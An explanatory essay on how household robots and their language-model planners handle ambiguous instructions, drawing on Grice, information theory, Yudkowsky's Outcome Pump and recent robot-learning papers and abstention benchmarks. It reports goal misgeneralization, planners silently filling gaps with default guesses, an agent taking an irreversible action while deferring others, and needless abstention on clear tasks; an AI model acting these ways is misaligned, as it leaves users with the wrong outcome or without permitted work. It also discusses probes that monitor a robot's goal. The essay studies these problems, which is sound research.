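People rely on short instructions all day with few accidents, even though these instructions leave out so much. H. P. Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975), a work of philosophy about how people convey more than their words mean, explains this by treating conversation as cooperative. Speakers and listeners normally share some purpose and expect each other's contributions to serve it. The maxims that follow from this include giving as much information as the purpose requires, and no more.

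Grice's comparison with practical help fits robots closely. If he is mending a car and needs four screws, he expects a helper to hand him four, rather than two or six. He could have just said "screws", because the helper can count the four empty holes. He also expects help to suit the moment. Someone mixing the ingredients for a cake doesn't want an oven cloth yet, although she may want one in half an hour. A helper can therefore infer some of what is wanted from the stage the task has reached.

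Listeners also infer what kind of request is being made. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, a person who hears "Could you close the door?" usually closes it, though the sentence is literally only a question about whether he can.

Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much, since extra information might merely waste time. But he noted that it could also raise side issues or make listeners think it was included for a reason. If someone asks for "the small red mug" in a kitchen with one mug, a careful helper may start looking for the large one. Extra words can cause worse problems for robots, as when OpenVLA's success rate fell steeply after an irrelevant remark. Telling people to spell everything out can therefore cause new failures, at least with models like OpenVLA.

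Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, go further and argue that any efficient language must look ambiguous. Their target is Noam Chomsky's suggestion that ambiguity shows language to be poorly designed for communication. The argument starts from the listener's uncertainty about which meaning M the speaker intends, H[M]. If the context C carries any information about the meaning, then on average the uncertainty is lower for someone who knows the context:

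H[M] > H[M | C]

An efficient speaker supplies only the second, smaller amount, since the listener already has the rest. But Claude Shannon proved a basic theorem of information theory: removing H[M] bits of uncertainty takes at least H[M] bits of information, unless one accepts some risk of error. Someone who hears the words without the context will therefore be unsure what the speaker meant.

Suppose both blue mugs from the rack are in the dishwasher, and the speaker and her listener both know it. Only the two red mugs are left, so the context has already supplied one bit, and she can say "the small mug" without mentioning a color. Her listener will know which mug she means. Someone on the phone who remembers all four mugs but doesn't know about the dishwasher couldn't tell whether she meant the small red one or the small blue one.

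The paper's second argument is that ambiguity can save effort. Short or familiar words are easier to say and understand, so a language saves effort by using one such word for several meanings that rarely come up in the same context. "Run", for example, can mean a jog, a score in baseball or a tear in a stocking. The saving disappears when the meanings compete in the same context. If one word meant both left and right, it would be hard to give directions. The four mugs hang side by side and serve the same purpose, so context doesn't show which one is meant.

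Piantadosi and colleagues see no clear way to test the first argument, which is a mathematical demonstration, but they tested the second by counting the meanings of word forms in English, German and Dutch. Shorter and more frequent forms had more meanings in all three languages. The results for syllables were less consistent, and in German the main analysis found that longer syllables appeared in more words, the reverse of the prediction. The counts are good evidence that languages reuse their easy words, but they don't measure how often listeners recover the right meaning. For that, the researchers rely on other studies of people, and from these they judge miscommunication rare enough to ignore as an approximation.

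### When the listener has a different context

Both arguments depend on two conditions that a robot may not meet. Piantadosi and colleagues state the first: speaker and listener must have the same, or very similar, ways of encoding meanings, and the same ability to use context. The second is that working out the intended meaning must take little effort. They quote the linguist Stephen Levinson's claim that "inference is cheap, articulation expensive". That is plausible for two people talking, but AmbiVer needed several seconds to judge whether an instruction was clear, and the person could have said "small red" in less than one second. If the robot is slow enough, the speaker may need to give more detail.

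Losing the shared context is the more serious problem. When a new robot that doesn't know the person's habits hears "the mug", it treats the four mugs as equally likely and has 2 bits of uncertainty, while her husband has almost none. That is inconvenient, but at least the robot's own estimate of its uncertainty is high, so it has a reason to look further or ask.

A robot with the wrong context can do worse than one that picks at random. Suppose a robot has learned from other households that people mostly want the large blue mug, so it assigns that mug a probability of 70% and the other three 10% each. But this person wants the small red mug 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. The robot still calculates an entropy of 1.36 bits and expects to be wrong 30% of the time, but it will be wrong 90% of the time, compared with 75% if it picked at random. The entropy calculation can't reveal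 the error because it uses only the robot's own probabilities.

Juba and colleagues, cited by Piantadosi and colleagues, argue that ambiguity still allows efficient compression when speakers and listeners start from different probabilities, as long as the difference is bounded. People also accept longer words to avoid mistakes when they know that the channel is bad. Pilots, for example, say "Bravo" and "Charlie" because letter names sound alike over a noisy radio. A household could likewise name its mugs to make instructions about them less ambiguous.

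People are also quite good at noticing the kind of ambiguity that causes problems for a robot in a room. In an experiment by Ferreira, Slevc and Rogers, which Piantadosi and colleagues describe, speakers tended to say "small bat" instead of "bat" when a large bat was also present. They were much less likely to say "baseball bat" when the other object was the animal. So a person who can see all four mugs may well ask for the small red one unprompted. But she can't account for a mug she has forgotten about or can't see, and she won't specify which one she wants if she assumes the robot knows which is hers.

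Grice for a time thought of cooperation in talk as something like a contract. The participants have a common immediate aim, such as mending a car, and they fit their contributions together and carry on until both are willing to stop. He found that this didn't suit quarrels or letter writing. Fetching a mug is much closer to mending a car, and a person who gives a robot a four-word instruction is treating it as a partner on those terms, so her brevity is reasonable only if the robot can do its part.

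### Limits that nobody thinks to state

The speaker could easily list the details discussed so far if someone asked. A goal also includes limits on how the robot reaches it, and she would never think of many of those. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* makes an argument about these limits, using a thought experiment about a device called the Outcome Pump.

The pump resets time until a specified outcome occurs by some physically possible route. It isn't sentient and doesn't take instructions in English. A man in a wheelchair tries to use it to rescue his elderly mother from a burning building. He identifies her with a photo and sets the pump to favor outcomes in which she is farther from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. The pump has a button to press if the user regrets a wish, and its settings make any future in which the user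 presses it extremely unlikely. A burning beam falls on the man before he can reach the button.

Set out in steps, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A request specifies an outcome, and many courses of events lead to it.
2. The speaker overlooks the terrible ones, because she would never consider them. "Get my mother out" sounds safe since no human rescuer would think of blowing up the house.
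3. A powerful device that selects among courses of events only by the specified outcome may select a terrible one.
4. Forbidding bad courses one by one doesn't solve this. If the user rules out explosions, his mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck.
5. To exclude them all, the device would need the judgment by which the user recognizes them as bad, and that judgment draws on everything he values.

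A series of cases supports the last step. The man wants his mother alive, but also unburned and not traumatized. He would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though he would rather avoid it. He would not trade another person's life for hers, though it is less clear whether he would trade a convicted murderer's. Nobody can predict which of these values will matter in a particular situation. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". A device that shared all of the user's criteria would be safe, but the user would hardly need to make a wish.

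The first two steps apply to an ordinary kitchen with little change. A person who asks for a mug doesn't add "without emptying it over the laptop", because she wouldn't consider doing that herself. A robot run by a language model differs from the pump at the third step. The pump has only the user's formula, while a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people rescue their mothers by carrying them out of the door. The planner in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* added a rain jacket to a suitcase on its own, a small example of supplying what the user left out. A model trained on demonstrations also has the advantage that its movements resemble those people have made, whereas the pump can do anything physics allows.

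This reply also weakens the fourth step. The user has to forbid bad outcomes one by one only if the listener has no judgment of its own. A listener with common sense can infer many unstated limits. Yudkowsky's example depends on this, since he grants that exploding the building wouldn't occur to a human helper. His condition for a safe genie is close to the one Piantadosi and colleagues set for efficient speech. In both cases a short message is enough if the listener already has what the message leaves out, which is knowledge of the context for Piantadosi and colleagues and a set of values for Yudkowsky.

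The conclusion about an entire morality also seems too strong for a weak machine. Yudkowsky sets aside genies that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and a small wheeled robot with a tray has few ways to do harm. More limits matter if the robot has arms and access to a stove. Some of these limits apply to nearly every task, so people can state them once as standing rules.

A robot can have good judgment about each unstated limit on a task and still go wrong fairly often over a long one. If an errand has ten unstated limits, each a yes-or-no matter such as whether the robot may move the glass in front of the mug, a listener with no idea about any of them faces 1,024 possible combinations, or 10 bits of uncertainty. If the limits are independent and the listener is 99% sure of each answer, with well-calibrated confidence, only about 0.8 bits remain, and it gets all ten right about 90% of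 the time. With a hundred limits, the same listener gets all of them right only 37% of the time. Real errands are easier than this because most limits never come into play on a given trip.

There is little evidence so far on how reliably models restore such limits. In Butter-Bench's delivery task, the unstated limit was to wait until the person had taken the butter, and every model failed in most of its runs. The human operators sometimes failed too, so common sense was not always enough for people either. A robot also cannot work out some limits from general knowledge, such as that one of the mugs belonged to the person's late father and nobody else drinks from it.

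Yudkowsky answers the reply differently. In a note added in May 2024, he objects to readers who take the essay to claim that a highly intelligent AI would find human values hard to understand or predict. He writes that his point is about how complex those values are, and so how much one would have to get an AI to want. On that reading, a model's common sense solves only part of the problem. It is still useful, because developers can have a model that judges outcomes well review a plan before the robot moves. But a model can know a limit without acting within it. If asked, a robot's planner might correctly answer that the person would hate to lose her tea, and the robot might still pour it down the sink before bringing her the mug.

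## How a model fills the gap with the wrong goal

When an instruction leaves out part of the goal, the robot still needs something to aim for, so its model fills the gap from its training, which can go wrong in two ways. A planner may complete the instruction with whatever is typical in its training data. A VLA may have learned to act mostly on what it sees, so it reaches for the wrong mug even when the operator named the right one.

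### Default completion

Suppose a planner receives "bring me the mug" and an image of a rack with one white mug and one blue mug. It writes its plan roughly a word at a time. After "pick up the", it assigns a probability to each possible next word, say 60% to "white", 30% to "blue" and 10% to everything else. If the system always takes the most probable word, it writes "white". The model then predicts the rest of the plan from text that includes "white", so the later steps also mention the white mug. The controller receives "pick up the white mug", with no indication that the color was the model's 60% guess and not a detail from the operator.

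Default completion means filling an unstated part of the goal with the most typical option. The planner in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* probably added the rain jacket to the suitcase in much the same way. This is normal behavior, and robots would be tiresome to use without it, but good and bad defaults look the same in the plan.

The tendency goes back to how language models learn. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) describes the basic training task, in which developers remove the last word of a sentence from the web and the model learns to predict it. There is always a missing word, so the model always has to produce one. The paper also cites a 2020 test that put nonsense questions to GPT-3. When asked "Which colorless green ideas sleep furiously?", GPT-3 answered as if the question made sense. Showing it examples of better replies corrected its answers to this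 question and some others, but it still gave nonsense answers to many of them.

GPT-3 is old, and developers train current planners further, which can teach them to ask for clarification. But an ordinary plan is a list of steps, and that format doesn't require the planner to mark which details it assumed. A developer could add a field for assumptions, so that the plan reads "white mug (color assumed)". This would help only when the model recognizes that it is guessing, because a model that never considered a blue mug would leave the field empty.

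### What robots hear in training

A VLA's choice is harder to trace because the model may never write "white mug". One possible explanation for the choice is its training data. In *Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*, Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues (2026) counted the commands in several widely used robot datasets. ALFRED, in the last row of the table, contains household instructions, and developers seldom use it to train general-purpose VLAs.

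| Dataset | Commands | Distinct commands | Distinct words |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 3.7 million | 577 | 49 |
| TacoPlay | 214,000 | 403 | 74 |
| LIBERO | 6,500 | 112 | 79 |
| BRIDGE | 864,000 | 11,693 | 1,189 |
| Language Table | 7.0 million | 127,370 | 928 |
| ALFRED | 162,000 | 126,005 | 2,627 |

The commands given to RT-1 use a vocabulary of 49 words, which includes "jalapeno" and "upright" but not "mug", "not" or "if". People told the robot to pick up a banana but never to move one. Across the datasets, negations and conditions each appear in fewer than 2% of commands.

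These counts don't show that a VLA can work without the words, because Wanna and colleagues examined only the text. If RT-1's 577 commands were equally common, hearing one would give about 9.2 bits of information to someone who couldn't see the scene. Someone who could see it might learn anywhere from nothing to almost as much, depending on how many different commands people gave in the same scene.

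### How much the words can teach

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that people who record robot demonstrations tend to repeat one task in a fixed scene, so if a cabinet is in view, the instruction is almost always "open the cabinet". *APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same problem, and both papers use the same idea from information theory to explain why it matters.

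Let a be the action that the demonstrator took. The conditional mutual information I(ℓ; a | v) measures how much the instruction and the action reveal about each other, on average, to someone who already sees the scene:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction for an observer who sees only the scene. H(ℓ | a, v) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer also sees the action. Since H(ℓ | a, v) can't be negative, H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) can't exceed H(ℓ | v).

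Mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity can also be written in terms of the action:

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ)

The instruction can't reduce uncertainty about the action by more than H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once v is known.

If each training scene comes with one instruction, H(ℓ | v) is zero and the words add no information. If people in one kitchen ask for the white mug 95% of the time and the blue mug 5% of the time, the words can add at most 0.95 × 0.074 + 0.05 × 4.322, or about 0.29 bits. With ten equally common instructions in the same scene, they can add at most 3.32 bits.

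Xu and colleagues translate this into the cost of ignoring the words. Training pushes a VLA to give high probability to the demonstrator's actions, and its loss is the average of −log p over those actions. The lowest possible loss is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that uses the words and H(a | v) for one that sees only images. If H(ℓ | v) is at most some small number ε, then

loss with words ≤ loss without words ≤ loss with words + ε

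In the kitchen with the 95-to-5 split, a robot that always fetches the white mug matches 95% of the demonstrations. It gets every request for the blue mug wrong, but those requests are so rare that its average still looks excellent.

The bound doesn't prove that a VLA will ignore its instructions. Lian and colleagues' claim that vanishing mutual information "theoretically" prevents the model from learning to depend on language beyond what the scene provides seems too strong, since a VLA built on a pretrained vision-language model might go on linking "blue" to blue things even if its robot data never required it. When the bound is zero, using the words and ignoring them fit the data equally well, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the network learns whichever is simpler. The action expert, the part of the network that produces movements, normally starts from random weights, and a rule that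 depends only on images is simpler to find. This is plausible, but it describes a tendency, and at 0.29 bits ideal training would still teach the network to tell the two requests apart.

Each demonstration has many camera frames but only one instruction. Once the gripper is hovering over the blue mug, the image alone shows which mug was requested. So even if people ask for each mug equally often, the instruction probably matters most in the first few frames.

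### Training robots without instructions

Lian and colleagues trained VLAs without instructions and compared them with ordinary VLAs to test how well a robot could perform from images alone. The table gives the success rates of both in simulation.

| Test | With instructions | Without instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tabletop tasks | 47.8% | 44.7% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
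| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The ten tasks in LIBERO Goal share one scene, and 9.8% is about what a robot would score by always doing the same task. In the other tests, a robot could mostly infer the task from the scene, so a high score there is weak evidence that a VLA follows instructions.

The 97.4% result is just as informative, because the VLA learned from ordinary training to use the words when the same scene came with ten different instructions.

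Lian and colleagues also trained VLAs with and without instructions on two large collections of real demonstrations, one of them from RT-1. The loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without, which is more than 60% higher, though they call the two comparable. In a simulated test with unfamiliar visuals, the VLA trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the ordinary one succeeded 55.2% of the time. They present this as evidence that visual shortcuts fail in new surroundings. It also suggests that the ordinary VLA had learned something useful from the instructions, and so that how far a VLA ignores language varies with its training data.

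A robot can also use words without understanding them as a description of the task. Wanna, Luhtaru and colleagues reworded the instructions for ten simulated tasks in an earlier workshop paper, *Let's Talk About Language! Investigating Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets*. For example, "Put both the cream cheese box and the butter in the basket" became "In the basket, place both the cream cheese and the butter". OpenVLA's success rate fell from 66% to 32%. A robot that ignored words would have done equally well with either version. OpenVLA may instead treat a familiar sentence as a label for a familiar task, which is how Xu and colleagues summarize the results of several benchmarks. If so, rewording the sentence gives the model a label it hasn't seen.

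### Two attempts at a remedy

LangForce trains a VLA to prefer actions from which an observer could work out the instruction. Its objective is

log [π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v)] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

where π is the policy that uses words and p(a | v) is the one that doesn't. In the 95-to-5 kitchen, the scene alone gives "the blue mug" a probability of 5%, and seeing the arm go to the blue mug raises it to nearly 100%. That is a gain of 4.3 bits, compared with 0.07 bits for the white mug. The rare request therefore counts for much more.

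The network computes both policies using 64 extra tokens that collect information for the action expert. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the extra tokens contain information from the image alone if they come before the instruction, but can also use the words if they come after it. The robot needs only the order with the instruction first when it is carrying out tasks, so the method doesn't slow it down.

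On the simulated test with unfamiliar visuals, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the extra tokens without the new objective raised it to 57.5%, so the tokens account for little of the gain. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetables, LangForce completed 97 of 120 attempts, against 71 for the ordinary VLA. Those counts don't show how many failures came from picking the wrong vegetable rather than dropping the right one.

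The results are good, but it is less clear that the theory explains them. Averaged over the training data, the ideal objective equals I(ℓ; a | v), so the same bound applies, and there would be nothing to gain if every scene had exactly one instruction. The practical version also estimates how well the extra tokens predict the instruction when they have drawn only on the image, so they can't add information that the image lacks. Some of the benefit may come from preserving the language ability the model had before robot training. When Lian and colleagues gave both models a math problem after that training, the ordinary VLA produced gibberish, whereas LangForce could still solve it.

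APT, from June 2026, deliberately trains the action expert without words at first. The action expert learns which movements make sense in a scene while the vision-language model stays fixed. Xu and colleagues then add new layers that take in the instruction and train the whole policy. They reason that once the action expert has learned what it can from images, it can reduce its loss further only by using the words. This further reduction is still at most ε, so APT also needs some variety in the data.

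The clearest evidence for APT comes from a simulated pick-and-place test in which Xu and colleagues changed only whether the model received the early training without words. With that training, success rose from 56% to 84% on unfamiliar objects, and from 34% to 58% on unfamiliar objects in unfamiliar surroundings.

They also compared APT with LangForce and other VLAs on LIBERO-PRO, which alters familiar tasks in two ways. It either swaps the objects' positions and keeps the instruction, or keeps the scene and names a different object. These are averages over four groups of tasks:

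| Model | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, with the vision-language model also trained | 27% | 28% |

π0.5, a widely used VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, almost never adapted when the instruction named a different object. LangForce did so more often but coped worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suspect that tying actions so tightly to words made it neglect what it saw. APT did best in both columns and still failed nearly three times in four. Its developers ran the comparison, so an independent test would be useful.

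On a real arm, APT succeeded with unfamiliar objects in 17 of 20 attempts and π0.5 in 11 of 20, though the two systems also represented movements differently. One of π0.5's failures illustrates a wrong goal. When told to put a tea bag in a box, close the box, and then put a pepper on a blue plate, π0.5 tended to try to put everything in the box, even though it could do each part when asked separately.

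### Varied instructions in training, clear ones in use

Lian and colleagues recommend that developers collect more "ambiguous scenarios", meaning scenes where several tasks are possible and only the instruction determines which one the robot should do. The instructions themselves should be clear.

The difference shows up in the two entropies. Consider three ways of recording demonstrations in a kitchen with four different mugs:

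| What people say and do | H(ℓ \| v) | H(g \| ℓ, v) | What the robot can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always ask for "the small red mug" and fetch it | 0 bits | 0 bits | Fetch the small red mug, whatever the words |
| Always say "the mug" and fetch each one equally often | 0 bits | 2 bits | Fetch some mug |
| Ask for each mug equally often by its full description | 2 bits | 0 bits | Match the description to the mug |

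Good training data include different instructions for the same scene, because people ask for different things in it, so the entropy of the instruction given the scene, H(ℓ | v), is high. When someone uses the robot, her instruction and the scene together need to leave little doubt about her goal, which means a low H(g | ℓ, v).

A home where a robot can easily serve someone may therefore be a poor place for it to learn from her. If she asks for the small red mug every morning, the robot will rarely make a mistake. But if its developer trains it further on recordings from her kitchen, it may learn to fetch that mug regardless of what she says. If she later asks for the blue one for a guest, the robot may still bring the red one, even if she makes the instruction more detailed.

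### Looking for the goal inside the network

If a VLA has selected the wrong mug, it would help to know before the arm moves. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) looked for a representation of the goal in OpenVLA's activations. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO Goal, which share a scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.

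Researchers ran the model on the same image with two different instructions, copied activations from one run into the other, and measured how much the next movement changed. Copying the activations at the instruction's words moved the first part of the action 94% of the way to the other task at layer 8 of 32, but only 18% of the way from layer 16 onward. Copying them at the last token of the prompt had the reverse pattern, with the effect rising from 4% to 77%. Information about the goal thus passes from the instruction's words to the end of the prompt, mostly between layers 12 and 16.

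Whether an edit to OpenVLA's activations can change the robot's task depends on where it is made. Adding a fixed pattern of activations at the instruction's words in layer 8 made the robot switch tasks in 12 of 18 runs. Fixed patterns and one-time copies between layers 12 and 20 failed in all 158 runs. OpenVLA produces each movement as a series of tokens, and the later tokens can still draw on the original instruction. Copying activations at each of those tokens in layer 24 worked in 15 of 18 runs.

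Srivastava and Aqlan also gave the robot prohibitions, such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". It carried out the forbidden task in 95 of 120 runs (79%) and stalled in the other 25. Its success rate on ordinary instructions was 78%, so adding "not" made no detectable difference. A simple classifier could detect the word perfectly at layer 4 of the network, but the word didn't change which task the activations indicated.

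The information bound also helps explain this. None of the ten instructions used to fine-tune OpenVLA contained a negation, so "not" could not help predict the actions. The robot had learned to use "bowl" and "stove" because those words distinguished the training tasks, but even with these words it was unreliable. When Srivastava and Aqlan combined familiar objects and places in new ways, the robot sometimes did a task it already knew, such as putting the bowl on the stove when they had asked it to put the cream cheese there.

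Finally, they trained a probe, a classifier that estimates from the activations which of the ten tasks the robot is pursuing. They changed the instruction partway through 285 runs. The robot followed the new instruction in only 35% of them, and less often when the change came late. This fits the idea that images outweigh words once a movement is under way. Sixty steps after the change, the probe flagged 88% of the runs in which the robot hadn't complied and 13% of those in which it had. A classifier that used only the camera image and the text of the instruction did about as well, so reading the activations gave no clear advantage.

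The study doesn't show that a probe can reveal a wrong goal before the robot moves. The activations exist before the first motor command, so a probe could read them in time, but the reported scores come from sixty steps later. The probe also covers ten known tasks in one simulated scene. To raise an alarm, a monitor would also need something to compare the reading with. If the operator says "bring me the mug" and the probe reports "white mug", the reading is consistent with her instruction, so the monitor couldn't tell from it that she wanted the blue one. At best, the robot could show her the reading and let her correct it, as she could with a written plan.

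### Whose mistake is it?

In all these cases the robot adopts a goal other than the one the operator meant, which is goal misspecification in the broad sense. Kenton and colleagues use "misspecification" differently, to mean a mistake by the system's designer. For example, a developer might reward a robot for bringing any mug, forgetting that people care which one they get. An operator who says "the mug" is giving a normal instruction to a finished system, not designing one.

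Goal misgeneralization is different again, because the training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues also require that the system could have done what its designers intended. Three robots that all bring the white mug show how the cases differ:

| What happened | Did the instruction identify the right mug? | Was the training feedback correct? | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| She said "the mug", and the planner assumed white | No | Yes | More information about what she wants |
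| She said "the blue mug", but in training that rack always meant white | Yes | Yes | More varied training |
| She said "the blue mug", but the developer had rewarded bringing any mug | Yes | No | A corrected reward |

The robot in the second row shows goal misgeneralization if it was capable of fetching the blue mug. Srivastava and Aqlan also describe OpenVLA's disregard of prohibitions as goal misgeneralization. A robot that stalls or moves its arm aimlessly doesn't qualify, because it isn't competently pursuing a goal.

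One of Shah and colleagues' experiments closely resembles the 95-to-5 kitchen. They trained an agent in a simple game to collect apples while avoiding monsters, with shields available for protection. In short training games, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields was a good strategy. In longer games, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. The training games contained evidence that only apples earned points, but an agent that overvalued shields still did well enough. Training the agent on longer games, which included periods without monsters, fixed the problem.

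It isn't always clear whether a failure is a designer's mistake or misgeneralization. Kenton and colleagues count the training data as part of the specification, so they could call a dataset with one instruction per scene misspecified. Shah and colleagues ask whether the feedback was right for the examples the system saw, and by that test the same dataset is fine. Either way, the remedy is to collect different data. Default completion is easier to separate from both, because a model with flawless training and generalization could still bring the white mug, which fits "the mug".

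### Would a more capable model guess right?

Default completion will improve in many cases as models do, because better models know more about people, notice more in a scene and draw better inferences.

A more capable model estimates probabilities better from the evidence it has, but greater ability doesn't supply missing evidence. If a user wants the small red mug on 70% of days and nothing the model can observe predicts the other days, even a perfect reasoner that knows the 70% figure will guess wrong 30% of the time.

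Giving the robot access to more data can supply some of the missing information. If a user drinks from the large mug whenever she works from home, a robot that can see her calendar will choose better. The improvement comes from what the robot knows, so a modest model with her calendar might choose better than a much more capable one without it. Some facts also leave no record, such as a decision she may have made a second ago to use a different mug.

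An experiment by Shah and colleagues separates these two kinds of difficulty. They prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, to evaluate expressions such as "j + o − 6" by asking the user for the unknown values. Gopher correctly asked for j, which it could not have worked out through arithmetic. But all ten examples in its prompt had two unknowns, and when the researchers gave it "6 + 2", it asked, "What's 6?" A more capable model should avoid that question because 6 is already a known value, but it would still have to ask for j.

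## How often robot planners act on instructions they cannot resolve

A robot that can't tell which mug a person wants can ask, look around or wait. Three benchmarks test whether planners do so. RoboAbstention counts how often a planner holds back from acting, AmbiK checks whether it asks about the right instructions, and REI-Bench counts how many tasks it finishes.

### Instructions that call for holding back

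Yeke and colleagues built RoboAbstention, published in May 2026, from 1,250 images of everyday scenes, 250 from each of five datasets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 listed the objects in each image with their colors, states and locations, and named some everyday objects that were absent and would be surprising to find there. A rule-based program searched these lists for problems and wrote instructions from 171 templates. If a list contained two red bowls, for example, the program could write "pick up the red bowl". It wrote 6,069 instructions in eight categories, and the researchers count abstaining as the right response to all of them.

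Each planner received an image, an instruction and a prompt describing the planner as a robot with a camera and a gripper. GPT-5.4 Mini then labeled the reply "act" or "abstain". A refusal, a clarifying question and an offer to do something else all counted as abstaining. On 200 replies that four people had also labeled, the model's labels matched the people's final labels 97.5% of the time.

Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model specialised for robot planning, abstained on 16.5%. Llama 4 Maverick abstained on 18.8% overall and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. The last column of the table pools all six models.

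| Category | Instructions | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several objects fit ("the wooden block") | 420 | 6.0% | 1.9% | 2.4% | 0% | 2.6% |
| Underspecified ("move that over there") | 1,246 | 20.5% | 2.6% | 23.7% | 19.3% | 12.0% |
| Subjective ("my favorite drink") | 242 | 31.8% | 60.3% | 30.6% | 16.9% | 25.0% |
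| Object absent | 1,250 | 75.2% | 31.7% | 59.4% | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| False premise | 957 | 28.5% | 7.0% | 7.2% | 3.6% | 11.6% |
| Physically impossible | 50 | 26.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 9.3% |
| Missing capability, such as smell | 1,067 | 44.8% | 19.6% | 17.9% | 8.5% | 17.9% |
| Contradictory | 837 | 36.3% | 16.6% | 26.5% | 29.0% | 23.7% |

Only the top three rows concern ambiguity. Across those 1,908 instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained 18.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 19.9% and the robotics model 9.8%. Gemini's overall lead over Claude comes from the other categories, mainly missing capabilities, false premises and absent objects, so its overall abstention rate of 39.0% is a poor guide to whether it would ask which mug someone wants.

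The robotics model abstained on most requests that involved personal taste, but on hardly any where several objects fit the description. It also acted on nearly all requests that used "that" or "there" when nobody was pointing at anything. A word like "favorite" may make it easier to recognize that information is missing, but "that" and "there" should do the same when there is no gesture.

GPT-5.4 acted on 5,289 instructions, and Yeke and colleagues had GPT-5.4 Mini describe each of those replies and group them by type of mistake. In the largest group, 964 replies, GPT-5.4 picked one of several possible targets and carried on as if the choice were certain. In another 430, it made up a target, such as a red card beside a box where there was no card. In 110, it treated a matter of taste as a visible fact, for example by choosing the "ugliest" mug. Much of this looks like default completion,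 but the groups are based on one model's descriptions of another model's replies and can't show what caused the mistakes.

Some of the actions may have been sensible. If two red bowls are identical and the person would be happy with either, the robot should take one, but RoboAbstention would count that as a failure. Even if half of the 420 instructions with several matching objects were like this, the models would have acted on about 95% of the rest. Searching is also a reasonable response to a missing object, since the prompt said the robot could move around. In 287 replies that counted as failures, GPT-5.4 planned to look for the object and then continue with the task.

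Model size made little difference. GPT-5.4 abstained on 12.9% of the instructions, its Mini version on 14.2% and its Nano version on 12.5%. GPT-5.4 Mini abstained less often with more reasoning, dropping from 14.2% with no reasoning to 9.8% at the highest setting. Yeke and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to find workarounds. When several objects fit the instruction, abstentions rose with more reasoning, but only from 2 to 7 out of 420.

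### Inability or default behavior?

The original prompt told the planner to be "concise and action-oriented" and didn't mention abstaining. Yeke and colleagues changed the prompt for two models and tested them on 1,000 of the instructions:

| Prompt | Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | GPT-5.4 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.2% | 15.4% |
| With a policy on when to abstain | 90.8% | 88.3% |
| With worked examples | 90.5% | 76.0% |
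| With both | 93.6% | 88.6% |

The models were the same under both prompts, and a page of text can't give a network visual abilities it lacks. So most of the low scores under the original prompt must reflect the models' default behavior, which was usually not to abstain even though they could.

It is less clear whether the models recognised the problems or just became reluctant to act. A program that answered "please clarify" to everything would score 100% on RoboAbstention, because none of its instructions is clear. Yeke and colleagues did not measure needless abstention. Their new prompts told the models to carry out clear tasks and included a worked example with a lone blue sponge beside a sink, but the researchers report no results on such tasks.

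The missing figure, how often a robot stops on clear instructions, matters a great deal in a home. Suppose one instruction in ten is unresolvable, and a robot with the combined prompt also stops on 20% of the clear ones. In a thousand instructions, it would stop on about 94 unresolvable ones and 180 clear ones. The 20% is invented, and the true figure could be close to zero or much higher.

There is a little evidence against blanket refusal. With the policy alone, GPT-5.4 Mini's abstention rate varied from about 50% to 97% across most categories, so it was responding to something in the instructions. The robotics model usually abstained on 84% to 100% of each category, which makes it harder to tell whether it was too.

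The policy also listed the same kinds of problem that the benchmark contains. A developer who knows in advance what will go wrong can write such a list, but a robot in a household will encounter problems that aren't on it.

The same system can be too cautious in some cases and not cautious enough in others. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests software agents, describes a case in which the model Opus carried out one irreversible action while deferring two others. In another case, Opus delayed a harmless action by asking an unnecessary question.

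### The same task with a detail removed

Testing whether a planner asks needless questions requires clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, one clear and one ambiguous, that differ in as few words as possible. In one pair, the robot has to make coffee and pour it "into a ceramic mug" or just "into a mug", and the kitchen contains a ceramic mug and a glass one. The dataset is entirely text, so the planner receives a list of about 23 objects on average instead of an image. Language models drafted the tasks, and people reviewed them.

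The ambiguous versions fall into three types according to what the robot needs to know:

- **Preferences (42%):** only the person can say which mug she wants, so the robot should ask.
- **Common sense (42.5%):** the robot should work out for itself that bread goes in the toaster.
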